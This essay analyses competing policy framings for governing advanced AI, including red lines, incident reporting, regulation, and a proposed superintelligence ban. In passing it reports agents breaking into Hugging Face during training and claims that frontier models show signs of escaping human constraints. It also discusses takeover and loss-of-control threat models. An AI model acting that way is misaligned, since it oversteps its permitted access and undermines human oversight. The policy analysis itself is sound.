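Sears described what protecting humanity would involve before he studied why states fail to do it. In 2020 he compared existing policies for national security, which protects the state, and human security, which protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence. He thought neither suited man-made dangers that could end civilization, and that national security policy could make those dangers worse. A country might do this by building a riskier AI system because it fears a rival's.

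Existential security treats humankind as the referent object, the thing to be protected. Sears wanted states and global institutions to protect it through mutual restraint and resilience, and to plan across generations. For AI, restraint could mean a common limit on training the most capable models. Resilience could mean keeping hospitals and power grids able to run if their AI systems fail or have to be switched off.

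The choice of whom to protect can change a decision completely. The United States has about 340 million people, roughly 4% of the world's population. If its officials counted only American lives, they would calculate 3.4 million expected deaths from a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Counting everyone alive raises the figure to about 82 million, and counting later generations raises it much further.

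The main weakness is that nobody has the authority to enforce restraint on behalf of humanity. The great powers would have to do it, and Sears himself blamed their rivalry for past failures.

In *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, Hobson and Corry (2023) fear that if the idea succeeded, a "global security elite" would pursue its own interests in humanity's name. People have often used violence in the name of humanity and civilization, and have excluded those they called savages from both. Speaking of one humanity can also hide that some people create most of a danger while others are most exposed to it.

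They add that the conditions for some future harm can exist almost anywhere, so measures against those conditions could spread without limit. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", which considers global surveillance as a defence against inventions that could destroy civilization.

If a few governments and companies declared that humanity's safety required that only they train advanced AI models, they would gain the kind of control that makes a coup easier. But national security policy also concentrates power, and it does so on behalf of fewer people. One way to test people who claim to speak for humanity is to ask whether they would give anything up. A limit that halted the leading company's own training runs would be harder to dismiss as a grab for power than a licence that only the leading company could get.

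### A threat that rivals share

Rival states can cooperate if they fear the same thing, even if they don't agree about humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, have worked on this basis since 2023. Wasil and Durgin quote the scientists' proposal for red lines that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems wouldn't cross these lines. The scientists also asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

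Similar language appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, on November 16, 2026, in an essay whose title means "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance". Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone.

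The same essay criticizes unnamed countries for stretching "national security" to cover AI and for imposing export controls. Qing Yuan therefore describes a danger to humanity but objects when individual states securitize AI. The position is consistent, and it suits a government that wants access to foreign chips.

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slower development, and some may read it as the journal's own view. Two months earlier, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay on his fears about AI. Thorbecke reports in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen put social instability caused by deepfakes and influence operations first, and cyberthreats second. Chen didn't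 mention extinction. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi went further than either essay. He wanted an international body with real power to act, and said it would be better to slow down slightly than to rush.

The best argument for this framing is that it requires very little of the participants. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens would want to know about a runaway AI agent before it reaches their hospitals. The weakness is that rivals may have only their less important fears in common. Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Such cooperation could build trust, but it wouldn't by itself restrain anyone's frontier models.

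### Does any of this bind anyone?

Two international appeals followed in November 2026. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments didn't sign, nor did Google or Meta. On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and to share information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

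Neither appeal is legally binding, nor are the scientists' statements. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to pursue his framework. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau said he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

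In a message to the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested enforcing the Call by requiring companies to accept its principles before they get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. This requirement could affect American and Chinese companies even if their governments never signed. It would work only if the signatories passed laws to impose it and were willing to exclude a popular product whose maker refused.

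Domestic law also matters for the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and that the White House accord sets no reporting deadlines. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Chinese officials have nevertheless visited AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. A government that wants to restrain its own developers can do so without waiting for a treaty.

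### Rules like those for aircraft and medicines

Guterres told the UN Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The methods are well established. Before an American company first tests a new drug on people, it must send regulators its plan and wait 30 days. It then runs trials on growing numbers of patients and needs approval before selling the drug. After a plane crash, investigators independent of the aviation regulator look for causes to prevent the next one. Courts can make manufacturers pay for harm. Engineers also leave safety margins, typically designing an aircraft's structure to bear 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service.

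This approach appeals for AI largely because it doesn't require an enemy. A regulator can take a faulty system out of use without proving that anyone meant harm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that nobody can eliminate every risk from AI, so governments need permanent management and long-term planning more than emergency powers. Such a policy leaves more room for social and economic concerns, and rivals can adopt the same rules because neither is named as the threat. For this to work across borders, they say, governments will need to build trust, manage risks openly and to common standards, and update their rules quickly.

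The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the next model may arrive before tests of the current one are over, whereas a wing doesn't become more dangerous while engineers test it. Suppose a regulator decided that models able to complete cyber tasks of a certain length were dangerous, and made developers stop at two-thirds of that length, a safety margin of 1.5. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, continued development would use up the margin in less than three months.

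Regulators may also depend too heavily on the companies they oversee. American officials had delegated part of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people. Liability has a limit too. A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $5 trillion in damage, so liability would give it a reason to take into account at most a tenth of that harm, unless the law required insurance or held its managers personally responsible.

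Product-by-product approval would also miss gradual disempowerment. A regulator could find each AI accountant, teacher and manager safe while people lost their influence to all of them together.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that questions how soon and how suddenly AI will change the world. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but remained tools. They expected AI's main economic effects to take decades, because companies have to turn a new method into products and people then have to reorganize their work around them. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, since owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked.

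Narayanan and Kapoor oppose non-proliferation, by which they mean restricting powerful models to a few organisations. They think the knowledge will spread anyway, and that dependence on a few companies creates single points of failure. A model also lacks the context to block every misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud when the message is sent. They prefer resilience, which includes downstream defences like this one, competition, open models and better-informed governments.

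A major advantage of this approach over restrictions on models is that it still works once a model has leaked. The recent AI-assisted attacks in Britain support it to some extent, because most of them exploited old weaknesses that organizations can fix. Wider access to models would also make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to misunderstandings of their framing. They denied that "normal" meant trivial or predictable. Their central claim was that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. They argued that many decisions come between a new ability and its effects, so institutions have many chances to intervene. They thought this would hold even if AI systems improved themselves, because many limits on a system's power lie outside the system.

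Two months later they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research soon leads to superintelligence. Both groups agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. That is a substantial concession, because a government can't watch for secret research by monitoring only products on sale.

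The events of 2026 cast doubt on the claim about deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and testing, before anybody had sold the models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving agents access to real networks is itself a kind of deployment, and that better outside controls would have stopped them. That answer is reasonable, but it means that customers' slow adoption of a model does not protect against accidents inside the company.

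Slow adoption also depends partly on people choosing to be careful. Hegseth wants new models in military service within 30 days, and criminals don't wait for approval. Fast progress in a laboratory is weaker evidence against the essay, which is mainly about effects on society. AI systems recently made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics within months, as BetaKit notes, but that did little to change how hospitals work. Still, a mathematician can check a proof without running a clinical trial or rebuilding a factory. Much AI research is similar, because it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers the company already owns. The constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may be weakest there.

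### A developer about to automate its research

Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Suppose a company is about to hand 90% of its research to 50,000 copies of a model to train a successor, and has no plans to sell the current model.

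If the copies did their share almost instantly and people did the other 10% at the usual pace, research would go at most ten times faster. Limited computing power might keep the gain well below that. At ten times the usual speed, six months would produce about five years of progress. If each copy proposed ten changes a day, the company's 1,000 researchers would have less than a minute to review each one.

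| Framing | Before the company starts | While the project runs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential security | It waits until the leading states agree on common limits | International inspectors check every leading developer | An international body |
| Shared threat | It shows its government that the system won't cross agreed red lines | Governments warn each other about incidents and near misses | Each government, within its own borders |
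| Risk regulation | It tries the system on a small share of the work and then applies for a licence | Independent investigators examine failures, and the regulator enforces a safety margin | The regulator |
| AI as normal technology | It discloses how much research AI does, but needs no special permit | It reports incidents, protects whistleblowers and keeps people in control | Mainly the company, with regulators or courts stepping in after harm |

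An official who feared only a rival state would want something else, namely for the company to go ahead quickly behind better locks.

Under all four alternatives, the company must tell someone outside what it is doing. They differ on whether it must also wait for permission, and the answer depends largely on how much automation speeds up research. If research became 1.5 times faster, investigators could learn from early failures and regulators could change the rules. If it became ten times faster, the company might have trained the successor before anyone finished the first investigation. Regulators could therefore begin by requiring developers to measure and report this speedup.

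The "human approval" that the scientists in Beijing proposed would also need a precise definition. It could mean as little as one manager signing off on the whole project, but requiring real approval of every change would slow the work so much that the company would have little reason to automate it.

### Can governments combine them?

Security officials have already considered a combination of framings. On March 26, 2025, about 30 people, including Canadian security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, met in Ottawa to discuss possible futures for AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, lists the resulting security risks, including terrorism, war, rogue superintelligence, gradual displacement of people from decisions, and global tyranny. The recommendations include stronger cyber defences, income support for workers who lose their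 jobs, and checks to keep a chief executive or political leader from taking control of AI systems.

They do this by defining national security so broadly that it covers the economy, the environment and food. This breadth puts neglected dangers on the security agenda, but it also invites Hobson and Corry's objection that security measures could spread everywhere. In some areas those measures would be unnecessary, since a finance ministry can run an income-support scheme without an intelligence agency's help.

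Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also favour a hybrid. In their view, the effects of securitization depend less on whom it is meant to protect than on how people describe the threat and which measures they choose. A government may find it easier to act alone first and negotiate later, as the United States did with biological weapons. But if officials worry mainly about losing a race, the security apparatus they build may obstruct an agreement.

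Some policy tools are useful under several framings. Incident reports, for example, help a safety regulator, a rival government and a hospital that wants to protect itself. Others conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor value open models for resilience, but a treaty limiting dangerous abilities might have to forbid releasing them. Publishing details of a serious flaw also helps attackers until someone fixes it.

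Governments could sort AI systems by danger, applying ordinary regulation to most products and international limits to the few that might escape control or automate most AI research. Someone would still have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to need those limits. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that scientists estimate a system's risks and benefits, while a political process that includes citizens decides how much risk is acceptable. This resembles the public limit that Khlaaf and Myers West want, and it would prevent an AI company or intelligence agency from making both judgments alone.

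### Is a ban a security measure?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, quoted in Common Dreams, also wants a pause and a ban and says neither can wait until 2027.

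Supporters of a ban use a security framing when they argue that superintelligence could end humanity and that governments must therefore forbid it. Humanity is the protected object, the AI system is the threat, and prohibition is the response. In the Copenhagen School's terms, this argument is so far only a securitizing move, because Congress hasn't accepted it. Unusually for such a move, its sponsors are asking for an ordinary statute, with hearings and votes. Legislatures already ban dangerous products such as asbestos this way, without declaring an emergency.

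Some proposed bans, including the conditional one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, are closer to drug regulation. The Ottawa report similarly recommends that nobody develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Drug companies know which trials to run, but nobody has an accepted test for whether a superintelligence would stay under human control, so a conditional ban would work like a permanent ban until somebody invents such a test.

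Any ban needs a definition that developers can't easily evade. A broad list of precursor traits could outlaw products people already use, as Reason complains. A ban that named only superintelligence might take effect too late, after a company had automated the research that leads to it. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI would be a priority in the next Congress. Depending on its wording, such a ban could stop the company with 50,000 copies before it started, but only in the United States.
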